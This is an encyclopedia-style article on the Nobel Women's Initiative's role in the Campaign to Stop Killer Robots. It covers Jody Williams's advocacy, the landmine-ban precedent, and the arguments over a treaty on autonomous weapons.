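# The Nobel Women's Initiative and the campaign against killer robots

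## The organisation and its place in the campaign

The Nobel Women's Initiative is an advocacy organisation in Ottawa. Six women who had won the Nobel Peace Prize founded it in 2006 to support women working for peace, justice and equality around the world. Most of its work is unrelated to weapons technology, but from 2012 to 2020 it helped to run the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations that wants a treaty against weapons that choose and attack targets on their own.

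Jody Williams, an American who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1997 for the campaign to ban landmines, links the Initiative to the coalition against killer robots. She helped to found the Initiative, co-chaired its board until 2021, called for a ban on autonomous weapons in a 2011 article and became one of the coalition's principal spokespeople. It is easy to mistake what Williams did in her own name, or what the whole coalition did, for the Initiative's work.

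### Founders, members and money

The idea for the Initiative came up over tea in Nairobi in 2004, according to its *Gratitude to Liz Bernstein for 15 years of leadership* (2021). Shirin Ebadi of Iran, Wangari Maathai of Kenya and Jody Williams asked what the seven living women with a peace prize could do if they worked together. Hanel (2016), writing for the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings, gives Jody Williams a larger part, saying that she approached the other laureates and persuaded them to pool the influence and contacts that came with the prize. Rigoberta Menchú Tum of Guatemala and Mairead Maguire and Betty Williams of Northern Ireland also joined, making six. The seventh, Aung San Suu Kyi, was under house arrest in Burma and later became an honorary member. Leymah Gbowee of Liberia and Tawakkol Karman of Yemen joined in 2012, according to the Gunda Werner Institute's *Nobel Women's Initiative*.

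The Nobel Women's Initiative now has nine member laureates. Williams, Ebadi, Menchú Tum, Gbowee and Karman remain, and the newer members are Narges Mohammadi of Iran, Maria Ressa of the Philippines, Oleksandra Matviichuk of Ukraine and the Polish novelist Olga Tokarczuk. Tokarczuk joined in September 2026 and is the first member whose prize is for literature, according to the Initiative's *Nobel Prize in Literature laureate Olga Tokarczuk Joins NWI* (2026).

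The laureates lend their names and their access, and a small office organises delegations and training, mentors younger activists and issues public statements. The Initiative's *Acknowledgements and Gratitude* names ten staff for 2025 under the executive director, Maria Butler, one of whom left that December. It also names seven board members, none of them a laureate. The funders it lists include the Oak Foundation, the Magos Foundation, the Norwegian Agency for Development Cooperation, Global Affairs Canada (the Canadian foreign ministry) and some thirty individuals, all without amounts. In *Letter from the Chair*, Roberta Clarke, who chairs the board, described 2025 as a difficult year for funding. The campaign against killer robots also lobbied the Canadian government, but the list of funders dates from five years after the Initiative gave up its part in running the campaign, so it is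 not evidence of a conflict of interest at the time.

### The weapons and the treaty

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once activated. UN documents call such weapons "lethal autonomous weapons systems", and campaigners call them killer robots. The definition depends on who or what picks the target, not on whether a pilot is on board. A Predator drone over Pakistan was not a killer robot, because a person thousands of miles away watched the screen and decided to fire. The same aircraft would become one if software made that decision. The Initiative's *Meet Jody Williams, Campaign to Stop Killer Robots*, a profile from about 2014, makes the same distinction, saying that drones need a human being to make the decision to kill.

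Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons. A 1995 protocol outlawed blinding lasers before armies had them in general use, and campaigners wanted the same kind of preemptive ban for autonomous weapons.

CCW parties decide by consensus, so one state's objection defeats a proposal even if a hundred governments support it. States that are developing autonomous weapons can therefore block a treaty against those weapons. Landmine campaigners faced the same rule in the 1990s and pursued their treaty outside the CCW.

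### Williams's 2011 article

In spring 2011, before the coalition existed, Williams made her case against killer robots in *Borderless Battlefield: The CIA, the U.S. Military, and Drones*, an article in the *International Journal of Intelligence Ethics* (Williams, 2011). The article is mostly about remotely operated aircraft and the American programme of targeted killing, which take up about twenty of its 27 pages.

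Williams first describes the growth of the Pentagon's drone programme between the fiscal years 2006 and 2010. The yearly budget for developing and buying drones rose from $1.7 billion to $4.5 billion, and the stock from under 3,000 aircraft to over 6,500. Using figures from the New America Foundation, a Washington research institute, she then counts 222 reported strikes in north-west Pakistan between 2004 and January 2011, which killed between 1,374 and 2,189 people. The foundation estimated that 21 percent of those killed were not militants. Williams argues that international law recognises no right to kill without warning outside an armed conflict, and that because CIA officers and contractors are not lawful combatants, their strikes are crimes wherever they happen.

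On page 23, Williams introduces autonomous weapons by citing Dave Grossman, a former army officer who wrote *On Killing*, for the view that people kill more easily the further they are from the victim, physically and emotionally. A drone operator at a computer in Nevada is already very far away, and a weapon with no operator takes that distance to its extreme. She adds that nobody could fully predict how such machines would behave, and asks whether a robot that committed a war crime would go before a military tribunal. She also describes an arms race that had already begun, with companies pushing for sales abroad and other countries copying the American systems.

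On drones, Williams wants the government to publish figures on the people it kills, explain its legal reasoning and obey existing law. On autonomous weapons, she goes further than one of her sources, Edward Barrett, an ethicist at the US Naval Academy, who had told Congress that unmanned systems called for better informed and better monitored decision-makers. Williams replies that this is not enough for fully autonomous machines: "Such weapons should be banned outright." Her conclusion adds that the ban should come before the weapons reach the world market. She doesn't name a treaty or negotiating forum, or legally define what the ban would cover.

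The two halves of the article are less closely connected than its structure suggests. Secrecy and the legal status of CIA officers are objections to how one government used a weapon, and they would apply equally if the CIA had used rifles. They do not show that a class of weapon should be illegal. The case for the ban rests on the few pages about distance, unpredictability and accountability. The article also does not separate drones from killer robots as clearly as the Initiative later did. Williams wrote that drones increasingly flew preprogrammed missions autonomously, and that all robots able to attack and kill were of concern, the fully autonomous ones "even more so". By about 2014 the Initiative was telling readers that killer robots are not drones. That was the better position for a campaign, because every government that owned or wanted Predators would have opposed a ban that seemed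 to cover them.

### Who asked first

Others had raised the idea of a ban before Williams took it up. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scientists, philosophers and lawyers, formed in 2009 with the roboticist Noel Sharkey as its chair. In its founding statement, the group proposed that governments discuss prohibiting armed autonomous systems, and held that machines should not be allowed to decide to kill people. Williams wrote in 2011 that activists and non-governmental organisations were speaking out more and more against the race to build autonomous war machines. She brought to the cause a peace prize and a record of helping to win a weapons ban.

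Other organisations followed quickly. The Dutch peace organisation IKV Pax Christi (now PAX) published a report on drones and robots in warfare in May 2011. Article 36, a small British group that works on the harm weapons cause, called for a ban in March 2012. Human Rights Watch, by far the largest of the coalition's eventual founders, published *Losing Humanity* with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic in November 2012.

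These dates show who spoke publicly first, but not who persuaded whom. Williams had worked with the same people on landmines and may have helped persuade Human Rights Watch to take up the issue, but the coalition's founding documents do not explain how the organisation came to do so. At least two other organisations published on the subject in the year and a half between her article and the Human Rights Watch report.

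### Founding and running the campaign

Representatives of seven organisations met in New York on 19 October 2012 and set up the coalition. They launched it in London on 23 April 2013, a day after a conference of 60 people from 33 organisations in ten countries. In its launch release, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2013) called for a preemptive and comprehensive ban on developing, producing and using fully autonomous weapons, through a treaty and national laws. The first quotation in the release is from Williams, who said that letting machines make life-or-death decisions on the battlefield "crosses a fundamental moral line". Sharkey said that killer robots were not self-willed "Terminator"-style machines, though Williams had opened her article two years earlier with *The Terminator*.

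A steering committee of nine organisations led the campaign. The release's description of each one shows how much work it had already done on autonomous weapons.

| Committee member, April 2013 | Earlier work on the issue that the release mentions |
| --- | --- |
| Human Rights Watch | *Losing Humanity*, November 2012 |
| International Committee for Robot Arms Control | Expert group on armed robots; supports a ban on autonomous targeting |
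| Nobel Women's Initiative | Williams's 2011 article |
| Article 36 (UK) | Call for a ban, March 2012 |
| IKV Pax Christi (Netherlands) | Report on drones and robots, May 2011 |
| Mines Action Canada | None |
| Association for Aid and Relief, Japan | None |
| Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs | None |
| Women's International League for Peace and Freedom | None |

The Initiative's entry stands out because it cites the work of one person, an article by its member Williams, which the release also lists in her biography. Article 36 and IKV Pax Christi had taken positions or commissioned research as organisations.

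The committee was the campaign's main decision-making body. By 2020 it handled membership, small grants, finance and staffing, and advised on policy and strategy, according to the campaign's *Annual Report 2020*. Grants to member organisations came to $425,100 in the year to March 2021, more than a third of the campaign's total income of about $1.16 million. The Initiative's seat therefore gave it a say over money and direction, though it was only one of nine members at first and one of eleven later. The campaign's *Steering Committee members* (2018) shows that Amnesty International and SEHLAC, a Latin American network, had joined by then.

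Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch led the campaign day to day as its coordinator from the start until March 2021, when Article 36 took over. The campaign was not a registered body, so other organisations had to hold its funds. In 2020 Mines Action Canada was its legal and fiscal sponsor, and Human Rights Watch handled charitable giving. Most of the income came from a group of anonymous private donors in Geneva, who gave through the Swiss Philanthropy Foundation. It is unclear whether the same arrangement applied in 2013. The Initiative's *Individual and institutional donors* also lists a fund at the same foundation, but foundations of this type pass on money for many unrelated donors, so the overlap is not evidence of a shared backer.

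Besides Williams's name, the Initiative contributed some campaigning experience. Its founding director, Liz Bernstein, had coordinated the International Campaign to Ban Landmines from 1998 to 2004, according to the Canadian Council for International Co-operation's *Liz Bernstein is the 2019 Karen Takacs Award Recipient* (2019). This was useful, but the committee already had such experience. Wareham and Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch had also worked on the landmine treaty, and Mines Action Canada had been set up to work on landmines.

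As an organisation made up of laureates, the Initiative was the obvious one to approach other peace laureates, more than twenty of whom had joined the cause by about 2014, the year of a joint statement. It could also reach women's groups that did not follow arms control. For instance, its profile of Williams appeared in a series for the yearly 16 Days of Activism against violence towards women, with a link for readers who wanted to help the campaign. Human Rights Watch, Article 36 and the robotics committee supplied the research and legal drafting. I think the Initiative mattered to the coalition mainly as a source of prestige. The launch release similarly describes it as an organisation that uses the prestige of the prize to make other women's work more visible.

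### Leaving the committee

According to the campaign's annual report, the Initiative "stepped down" from its seat on 31 December 2020. No public explanation from either side is on record.

In July 2020 five of the Initiative's staff members and two long-term consultants resigned together. *Nobel Women's Initiative leaders 'profoundly shaken' as seven staff step down* (Oppenheim, 2020) reported their complaint that leaders had dismissed repeated warnings about how the organisation treated its people. The board, then made up of five laureates, ordered an external review. The Initiative later published the findings, which included a "toxic, top-down, patriarchal culture" and racially charged harm to staff. The two co-executive directors left in December 2020 (*Welcome Tania Principe, Interim Executive Director*, Nobel Women's Initiative, 2021), the same month as the departure from the committee.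 The organisation published its farewell to Bernstein in January. In August 2021 the laureates handed the board to an interim group. In *Findings of the Independent External Review*, Williams and Gbowee apologised for having acted too late.

The most likely explanation seems to be that the office had just lost much of its staff and gave up an outside commitment, though this is a guess from the timing. The campaign was also changing. In November 2020 it adopted a new statement of its goals that covered policing and border control as well as warfare, and it was preparing to move its coordination from Human Rights Watch to Article 36. Either change could have been a natural moment for a founding member to step back.

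The Initiative may have stayed in the coalition as an ordinary member after leaving the committee, but this is uncertain. Surviving copies of the membership list are incomplete, so its absence from one of them does not show that it left. Many web pages still call it a committee member, but the campaign's own 2026 list does not.

There is little sign of later work on autonomous weapons. The Initiative's statements from September 2025 to early October 2026 have headlines about Gaza, Sudan, Iran, Ukraine, Syria, Afghanistan, Yemen and Honduras, among other subjects, but none mentions the weapons. Its list of media coverage includes a German article from February 2024, in *Tagesspiegel Background*, whose title means "You cannot surrender to a machine". The title sounds like the earlier argument, which suggests that someone connected with the Initiative was still making it three years after the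 organisation gave up its seat.

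## The landmine ban as a model

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots took its method from the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, the coalition that Jody Williams coordinated in the 1990s. The landmine coalition formed in 1992 and secured a treaty by December 1997, although the United States, Russia and China did not join. Campaigners call the method humanitarian disarmament. They try to ban a weapon because of the harm it does to people, even where armies find it useful. *The Growing International Movement Against Killer Robots*, a 2016 Human Rights Watch article, traces the idea to the landmine treaty, which non-governmental organisations won by working with small and medium-sized states.

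### From two organisations to a treaty

In *Nobel Peace Prize Laureate Launches Campaign to Stop Killer Robots*, a 2015 Democracy Now! interview, Williams recalled that the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation and a German organisation hired her to build a coalition. She was the only staff member, and they called the campaign international because it covered two countries. She then approached groups that already dealt with mines. Human Rights Watch and Physicians for Human Rights had worked on the first reports about the long-term effects of mines on people, Handicap International worked with amputees, and the Red Cross had figures from its field hospitals. The coalition eventually grew to more than a thousand organisations.

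Campaigners used this evidence to challenge the view, then held by most governments, that antipersonnel mines were lawful, defensive and useful. They published photographs of people who had lost limbs, added up the cost of clearing fields and caring for survivors, and cited studies that found mines made little difference to the outcome of wars. They also published lists of the governments that opposed a ban. At the UN talks they laid a simulated minefield in front of the meeting room, so that delegates had to walk through it, and put up a clock that counted new victims. Survivors handed over a million signatures.

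The delegates had to reach consensus under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). In 1996 they agreed on weak rules that distinguished "smart" mines, which switch themselves off, from "dumb" ones. Armies could still use both under certain conditions.

Canada then offered an alternative to the CCW. In October 1996 its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, hosted 50 states and 24 observers in Ottawa and closed the meeting by inviting governments to return in fourteen months to sign a finished ban, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). The new talks had different rules. Only states that supported a ban had full voting rights, and decisions could pass with a two-thirds majority. China, India and Russia did not take part. The United States took part but tried to weaken the text, and it never joined the treaty.

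Negotiators adopted the Mine Ban Treaty in Oslo in 1997, and 122 countries signed it in Ottawa on 3 and 4 December. It came into force on 1 March 1999. Its members promise "never under any circumstances" to use, make, stockpile or transfer antipersonnel mines. They have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear mined land, and they cannot opt out of individual clauses.

### The people who carried the method over

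Williams, Steve Goose, Mary Wareham and Liz Bernstein all brought experience from the landmine campaign. Bernstein, the first director of the Nobel Women's Initiative, had coordinated the landmine coalition after the treaty was signed, when it was working to get governments to join and comply. Williams told Democracy Now! that the coalition had planned for this stage early, giving diplomats its plan for the following year as the negotiations ended.

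When Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*, the international relations blog Duck of Minerva predicted that the organisation would lead a broad coalition with many of its partners from the landmine and cluster munition campaigns. The coalition matched this prediction when it launched.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The landmine campaign's approach to coalition-building also worked well for the campaign against killer robots. Governments agreed to hold talks in Geneva only six months after the launch, and by May 2020 the campaign had 160 member organisations in 66 countries.

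The landmine coalition had hospital records and survivors as evidence of harm, whereas the campaign against killer robots started before there were any known victims. As late as November 2015, the United States said there was broad agreement that such weapons did not exist. Activists now say that drones able to strike targets independently have been used in a few conflicts, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). But even a confirmed attack would be difficult to use as campaigners used landmine injuries, because a missile makes the same wound whether a person or a program chose the target, and an autonomous drone can look just like a piloted one from outside.

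A landmine is also a definite object. Canada could destroy its stockpile of 92,551 mines and know that it had finished. Autonomy, by contrast, is a function that engineers can add to a drone, a ship or a gun, and that an operator may be able to switch on and off. Human Rights Watch describes a South Korean sentry gun built for the North Korean border. The original version could fire automatically, but customers asked for safeguards, so the gun now alerts soldiers, who decide whether to shoot. Whether the gun is legal under a ban could depend on its settings.

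Perhaps the biggest difference between landmines and autonomous weapons is their military value. The United States wanted to keep mines for the Korean peninsula, but campaigners could plausibly argue that armies would lose little by giving them up. That argument is hard to make about autonomous weapons, which need fewer personnel, keep working when an enemy jams their communications, and react faster than a human operator. Several of the strongest military powers are developing them.

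Finally, Canada led the effort to ban landmines and Norway led the effort to ban cluster munitions, but by 2020 neither country, nor any other, had taken that role on autonomous weapons.

### The precedent of blinding lasers

The CCW protocol on blinding lasers is a closer precedent for a preemptive ban than the landmine ban is. Governments adopted it in October 1995, during the review of the convention that disappointed the landmine coalition. It prohibits laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. Human Rights Watch cites the protocol as a precedent for a CCW ban on autonomous weapons.

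Sweden and Switzerland took up the idea of banning blinding laser weapons in 1986. The Red Cross then held four expert meetings between 1989 and 1991 on the technical, medical, psychological and legal questions, and relied more on persuading governments than on shaming them. The United States first opposed a ban, then adopted its own policy against using the weapons and became a leading supporter. France and Germany had proposed outlawing deliberate blinding as a method of war, but the final protocol covers only weapons built to blind, as the United States wanted. Armies kept their lasers for measuring distance, guiding munitions and damaging sensors.

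The ban on blinding lasers may not be a useful precedent for autonomous weapons, because governments gave up so little. The lasers had hardly any military value and a single effect, which everyone could picture and dreaded. A similar agreement on autonomous weapons would probably ban a small class of machines that no army much wanted and leave the rest unregulated. The laser ban passed by consensus in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons because the major powers could accept it. They could not accept a landmine ban, so it was negotiated outside the convention. Campaigners against killer robots have few victims to point to, as with lasers, and face objections from major powers, as with landmines.

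### Rosert and Sauer's criticism

Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer, two German political scientists, compared blinding lasers, landmines and autonomous weapons in *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (2021). Like the campaign, they wanted a binding treaty, and Sauer belonged to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which helped found the campaign. But they thought the campaign had copied its predecessors too closely. In their view, the coalition-building, expert briefings and lobbying suited the new issue, but the main arguments, the kind of treaty proposed and the choice of forum did not.

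They criticised the name "killer robots" for making the problem sound like science fiction, which helped opponents call the talks premature. They also objected to the argument that autonomous weapons cannot tell civilians from soldiers, because this is always true of mines but may stop being true of weapons as software improves. Rosert and Sauer had already warned in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* that this argument makes the weapons acceptable once people believe the weapons can make the distinction. They recommended arguing instead that letting a machine decide to kill violates human dignity, however accurate the machine is.

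Rosert and Sauer advised campaigners to seek a treaty that requires meaningful human control over weapons, rather than one that bans a category of weapon. Such a treaty would not have to list every forbidden machine. Governments would still have to agree on how much control is meaningful, though, and Rosert and Sauer themselves called the concept fuzzy.

Their third suggestion was to stay in the CCW and change how its parties make decisions. The parties use consensus by tradition, and the convention does not strictly require it, so in theory they could vote. This seems the weakest part of their advice because states that rely on the veto have strong reason to defend it, and the parties were still deciding by consensus in November 2026.

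The campaign does not seem to have replied to the study directly, but its members had already defended a ban on other grounds. Human Rights Watch argued in 2016 that a complete ban is clearer and easier to enforce than partial limits, and attaches more stigma to the weapon. It said that governments allowed to own autonomous weapons under restrictions would be tempted to break those restrictions in a war. It also said that the campaign did not oppose military AI in general.

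Rosert and Sauer were closer to the campaign than their study's title implies. They acknowledged that the campaign had published its own outline of a treaty in 2019, which included a duty of human control. Campaigners have kept adapting since. *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026), a guide to campaigning in difficult times from Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic, recommends new messages, partnerships and tactics while keeping the method's basic principles.

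### Whether to leave the CCW

In *Killer Robots*, a *Georgetown Journal of International Affairs* article from when she still chaired the Initiative's board, Williams argued for moving the treaty negotiations. She wrote that because of the consensus rule, governments will end up negotiating the treaty outside the UN "unless the CCW dramatically changes course". In the meantime, she wanted states to adopt moratoriums and national bans, which had built momentum for earlier treaties. Belgium, for example, had banned landmines at home before the Ottawa talks.

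She dismissed as a diversion the complaint that nobody can define the weapons. Some governments probably do use it that way, but Rosert and Sauer, who wanted a treaty, also had trouble defining them. Negotiations could also move out of the CCW and stay within the UN, since the General Assembly can set them up by majority vote, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons.

The move came late compared with earlier campaigns. World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning 'Killer Robots'* points out that the landmine and cluster munition campaigns each left the CCW after one failed effort, in 1996 and 2006. Campaigners against autonomous weapons stayed for two conference cycles, partly because of the pandemic. Rosert and Sauer saw a better reason to wait. Only 30 states supported a ban in 2020, mostly from the global South, and Austria was the only EU member among them.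 The number of supporters may not be decisive, since the cluster munition talks began after only 25 states had backed a declaration, but those states included several European middle powers and momentum was growing.

The CCW's November 2026 conference still failed to agree on treaty negotiations. Løvold (2026) concluded afterwards, in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, that states wanting legal protection would have to seek it outside the CCW.

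One objection to a ban is that a treaty binds only the states that join it. Williams lists five countries pursuing greater autonomy in weapons, which are the United States, Israel, South Korea, Russia and China. If all five stayed out, the treaty might mostly restrain governments that had no such weapons. Supporters answer that a ban also makes a weapon shameful for countries outside it, and the Mine Ban Treaty offers almost three decades of evidence on that claim.

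### The Mine Ban Treaty's record

For most of that time the evidence favoured the supporters. Ninety-four countries have destroyed all their stockpiles, more than 55 million mines in total, and the number of states with mined land fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 in 2024, according to Global Rift. Human Rights Watch (2024) also credited the treaty with a drop in production and a virtual end to transfers. The stockpile figures come from *Landmine Monitor*, which the landmine coalition itself publishes.

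American behaviour is the best evidence that the treaty influenced countries outside it. The United States never joined, but it made no new mines, used mines only once, in Afghanistan in 2002, and paid more than any other country to clear them (Abramson, 2026, *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*). It is unclear how much of this restraint came from the treaty, because the country had stopped exporting mines five years before the signing.

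The restraint has since weakened. In 2024 the United States sent antipersonnel mines to Ukraine, breaking a 32-year moratorium, and in December 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, lifted the geographical limits on American use. Landmine Monitor (2025) found widespread use by Russia and Myanmar, which have not joined the mine ban treaty, and signs of new use by Ukraine, which is a member.

Five members also withdrew from the treaty because they decided they needed landmines again. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice on 27 June 2025, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines Action Needed to Reinforce Ban* (2025). Each withdrawal took effect six months later, the last on 20 February 2026. All five cited the security threat after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and Abramson reports that Finland, Lithuania and Poland planned to start making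 mines. Ukraine could not leave because the treaty forbids withdrawal during an armed conflict, so it announced instead that it would "suspend the operation" of the treaty. The other members said the text does not allow this.

Lebanon joined the treaty in May 2026, bringing the membership to 162, only four fewer than before the withdrawals. Mines and other explosive remnants killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020. The withdrawals can hardly explain this, since the earliest took effect in the last week of the year. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) attributes the rise mainly to Myanmar's civil war and to Syria.

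The withdrawals from the landmine ban are a bad sign for a treaty on autonomous weapons that the major powers don't join. Russia's neighbours accepted the ban when the risk of invasion seemed low, and left as it seemed to grow. A new treaty would require them to give up a weapon that armies value more, when that risk already seems high. Countries that used the weapons would also be harder to stigmatise, because outsiders often could not tell whether a person or a program had chosen a target. A treaty might still restrain its members and discourage exports, but the landmine record gives little reason to expect it to hold back a major power at war.

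Williams and the landmine coalition tried to stop the withdrawals with an appeal from Nobel laureates on 17 June 2025. The Nobel Women's Initiative's *Nobel Laureates Back the Ban on Antipersonnel Landmines* (2025) counts 100 signers, 19 of them peace laureates, while Human Rights Watch's *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025) gives 101. The signers included six of the Initiative's members and former Polish president Lech Wałęsa. The Initiative published the appeal but did not write it. The signers warned of harm to civilians and damage to long-standing legal norms, and criticised Russia and the United States.

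Williams added a military argument in the accompanying release: "Landmines do not stop an invasion or influence the outcome of a war." The five governments had concluded the opposite about their own borders. Tun Channareth, a Cambodian landmine survivor, handed the appeal to the treaty's president, and ten days later the three Baltic states gave notice that they were leaving the treaty.

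## The public case for a ban

Jody Williams had no victims to point to, so she argued from principle and from predictions about how armies would use autonomous weapons. She made most of these arguments in interviews and articles under her own name, but the Nobel Women's Initiative took the same position. According to Common Dreams (2013), Williams announced in February 2013 that the group's six laureates "fully support" a treaty banning the weapons.

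### Machines and the decision to kill

Williams's most basic objection is moral. She told Mitra (2016), in *'Machines can't make life & death decisions'*, that letting machines decide whether a human lives or dies was beyond her comprehension. In *Killer Robots*, a November 2012 interview with Democracy Now!, she said that soldiers often weigh other circumstances before they kill, and that a robot without compassion or empathy was very unlikely to do so.

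One objection to a ban is that armies already kill people whom no soldier has individually chosen. An artillery crew may never see the people its shells hit, and those people are no better off because a human gave the order. If a machine made fewer mistakes, requiring a human decision would lead to more deaths. Supporters of a ban reply that the artillery officer at least decided on that attack, at that place and time, and has to justify it. They also worry about the effect on society. At the first UN talks in May 2014, Germany said it did not want its society "to get used to the idea" of weapons deciding life and death, according to Human Rights Watch (2014).

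This reply gives a reason to want a person behind each attack, but it doesn't settle how many extra deaths would be acceptable for the sake of that principle. Rosert and Sauer argued that its advantage for campaigners is that it holds however good the software becomes.

### Robots that obey the law

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology who studied robot ethics for the US Department of Defense, thinks autonomous weapons could eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers do. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), he proposed software that would check each attack against those laws and block unlawful ones. A robot does not need to shoot first to save itself, and it does not panic or take revenge. Arkin was comparing robots with real soldiers, and in a 2006 US Army survey in Iraq, fewer than half of the soldiers and marines agreed that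 non-combatants deserved dignity and respect. He accepted that the technology was not ready and favoured a moratorium over a ban.

In the 2012 interview, Tom Standage, digital editor of *The Economist*, put a version of this argument to Williams, suggesting that programmers could build robot soldiers that would never commit rape or burn down villages. She cited the roboticist Noel Sharkey, who thought it ridiculous to expect such judgments from a machine, and then talked about compassion. Sharkey had said that a robot could not tell a little girl pointing an ice cream from someone pointing a rifle. Image-recognition software can now do that easily. It is much harder to judge whether a man with a rifle is a fighter, a farmer guarding his animals or a soldier trying to surrender, or whether the military gain from an attack justifies the danger to people nearby.

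Compassion is also a weaker answer than it seems, because soldiers who can feel pity can also feel rage. Human Rights Watch argued more convincingly in *Losing Humanity* that a robot without feelings would obey a dictator's order to fire on a crowd, which soldiers sometimes refuse. Arkin may well be right that a carefully designed machine could outperform frightened soldiers at some tasks. But his argument is about what a law-abiding army could build, and a treaty also has to deal with armies that break the law.

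### Who answers for a mistake

Williams raised accountability again in a 2014 joint statement, in which she and other laureates asked whether the commander, the robot's manufacturer or the software company would be responsible for an unlawful killing.

Michael Schmitt, then a law professor at the US Naval War College, replied to this kind of argument in 2013 by saying that people still program the weapon and decide to use it. A commander who sent such a weapon into a crowded town, knowing it could not recognise civilians, would be as guilty as one who shelled the town blindly.

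Williams's best counterargument is that nobody can foresee what the weapons will do. She told Mitra that if the United States and Russia each programmed a swarm of autonomous jets in secret, there would be "absolutely no way to predict" what would happen when the swarms met. Hackers could also take over a swarm and send it somewhere else. Liz O'Sullivan, who resigned from the AI company Clarifai in 2019 over its willingness to sell technology for autonomous weapons, gave a technical reason in the Nobel Women's Initiative's *Meet Liz O'Sullivan, USA*. She said that AI models can only handle what resembles their training data and often fail unpredictably when anything changes. A court would struggle to convict a commander for a failure that nobody expected.

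The gap in responsibility seems real but smaller than campaigners suggest. Existing law covers reckless use, and ordinary missiles also malfunction without anyone having committed a crime. Governments could accept automatic liability for damage their autonomous weapons cause, so that victims would receive compensation even when there was nobody to punish.

### Safer soldiers, easier wars

In 2012 Williams asked how much easier it would be for the United States to go to war if its soldiers did not have to face death, "when we already go to war so easily". In 2016 she said that leaders would no longer have to worry about dead bodies upsetting the public. Some governments at the May 2014 talks shared this concern.

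The same complaint applies to anything that protects soldiers, including body armour and cruise missiles, and few people want soldiers to die so that politicians will hesitate to go to war. Piloted drones already let a country attack without risking its own people. Autonomy could also let it fight a much larger war without finding more crews. Agnès Callamard, the secretary general of Amnesty International, warned in July 2026 that one operator could supervise dozens or even hundreds of drones, according to IPS's *From Castel Gandolfo to Campidoglio* (2026).

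Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch, who appeared with Williams in the 2012 interview, argued that taking soldiers off the battlefield shifts the burden of war onto civilians. This could mean only that civilians make up a larger share of the dead because fewer soldiers die while civilian deaths stay the same, which would leave no civilian worse off. The weapons would harm civilians only if more civilians died in total, either because wars became more common or because machines made more mistakes than soldiers. Arkin expected machines to make fewer mistakes, since a robot can wait for better information when a soldier under fire cannot.

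Williams also expected police forces to adopt the weapons once armies had them. In her Vice article *The Inevitabilities of Killer Robots*, written in about 2015, she pointed out that North Dakota had recently allowed its police to arm drones with tasers, tear gas and rubber bullets. Nearly everyone police encounter is a civilian, so the weapons would endanger civilians whether or not they could tell them from soldiers.

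### Whether the weapons are inevitable

Williams said in a talk for HagueTalks that "nothing is inevitable" unless people sit back and let it happen. In the Vice article, she argued that talk of inevitability was meant to discourage opponents, and that military contracts worth billions of dollars were driving development. No army had fielded the weapons, so none could claim to need them. Once one army fielded them, its rivals would have a military need for them.

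Sceptics can accept all of this and still doubt that a ban would work, because much of the technology is civilian and a government that holds back has to trust its rivals to do the same. Williams pointed to the landmine treaty, which had also seemed unlikely. The comparison is imperfect, because armies value autonomy in weapons more than they valued mines.

Her argument was also made for a time before the weapons were in use, and that time has probably passed. In 2014 the laureates cited experts who expected fully autonomous weapons within 20 to 30 years, and others who expected them sooner. By 2016 Williams said that roboticists thought her campaign's original estimate of a couple of decades was crazy. In November 2026 an Amnesty programme director said that the weapons were "no longer a hypothetical future threat", according to Common Dreams' *Rights Groups Call for UN Member States to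 Back Treaty* (2026). If Williams was right that other armies would need the weapons once the first armies used them, a ban is now harder to win. Campaigners have responded by stressing urgency. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warned that inaction would leave civilians "dangerously exposed".

### The laureates' statement of May 2014

The Initiative released a joint statement by 20 Nobel Peace Prize winners on 12 May 2014, the day before the first UN expert meeting on autonomous weapons. The full text appears in the Initiative's *Nobel Peace Laureates Call For Preemptive Ban on "Killer Robots"* (2014).

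In their statement, the laureates endorsed the campaign's goal of a preemptive ban and called it "unconscionable" to develop machines that could kill without human intervention. They noted that over 70 countries had drones and that many wanted to make them more autonomous. They listed the arguments for such weapons: robots keep soldiers safe, do not get tired or scared, and may cost less than crewed systems. They countered with the legal case in *Losing Humanity*, a 2012 report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, and with the robots' lack of compassion, the difficulty of holding anyone responsible for their actions, and the risk that wars would become easier to start. They ended by predicting a new arms race and asking whether humanity could afford one. The statement contains no new evidence and does not propose a text or a forum for the treaty.

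| Group | First signatories |
| --- | --- |
| Members of the Initiative (6) | Mairead Maguire, Rigoberta Menchú Tum, Jody Williams, Shirin Ebadi, Leymah Gbowee, Tawakkol Karman |
| Other people (8) | Adolfo Pérez Esquivel, Lech Wałęsa, Desmond Tutu, Óscar Arias Sánchez, F. W. de Klerk, José Ramos-Horta, John Hume, Muhammad Yunus |
| Organisations (6) | American Friends Service Committee, Amnesty International, International Campaign to Ban Landmines, International Peace Bureau, International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs |

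Betty Williams signed later, which brought the Initiative's members to seven, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Nobel laureates call for killer robots ban* (2014).

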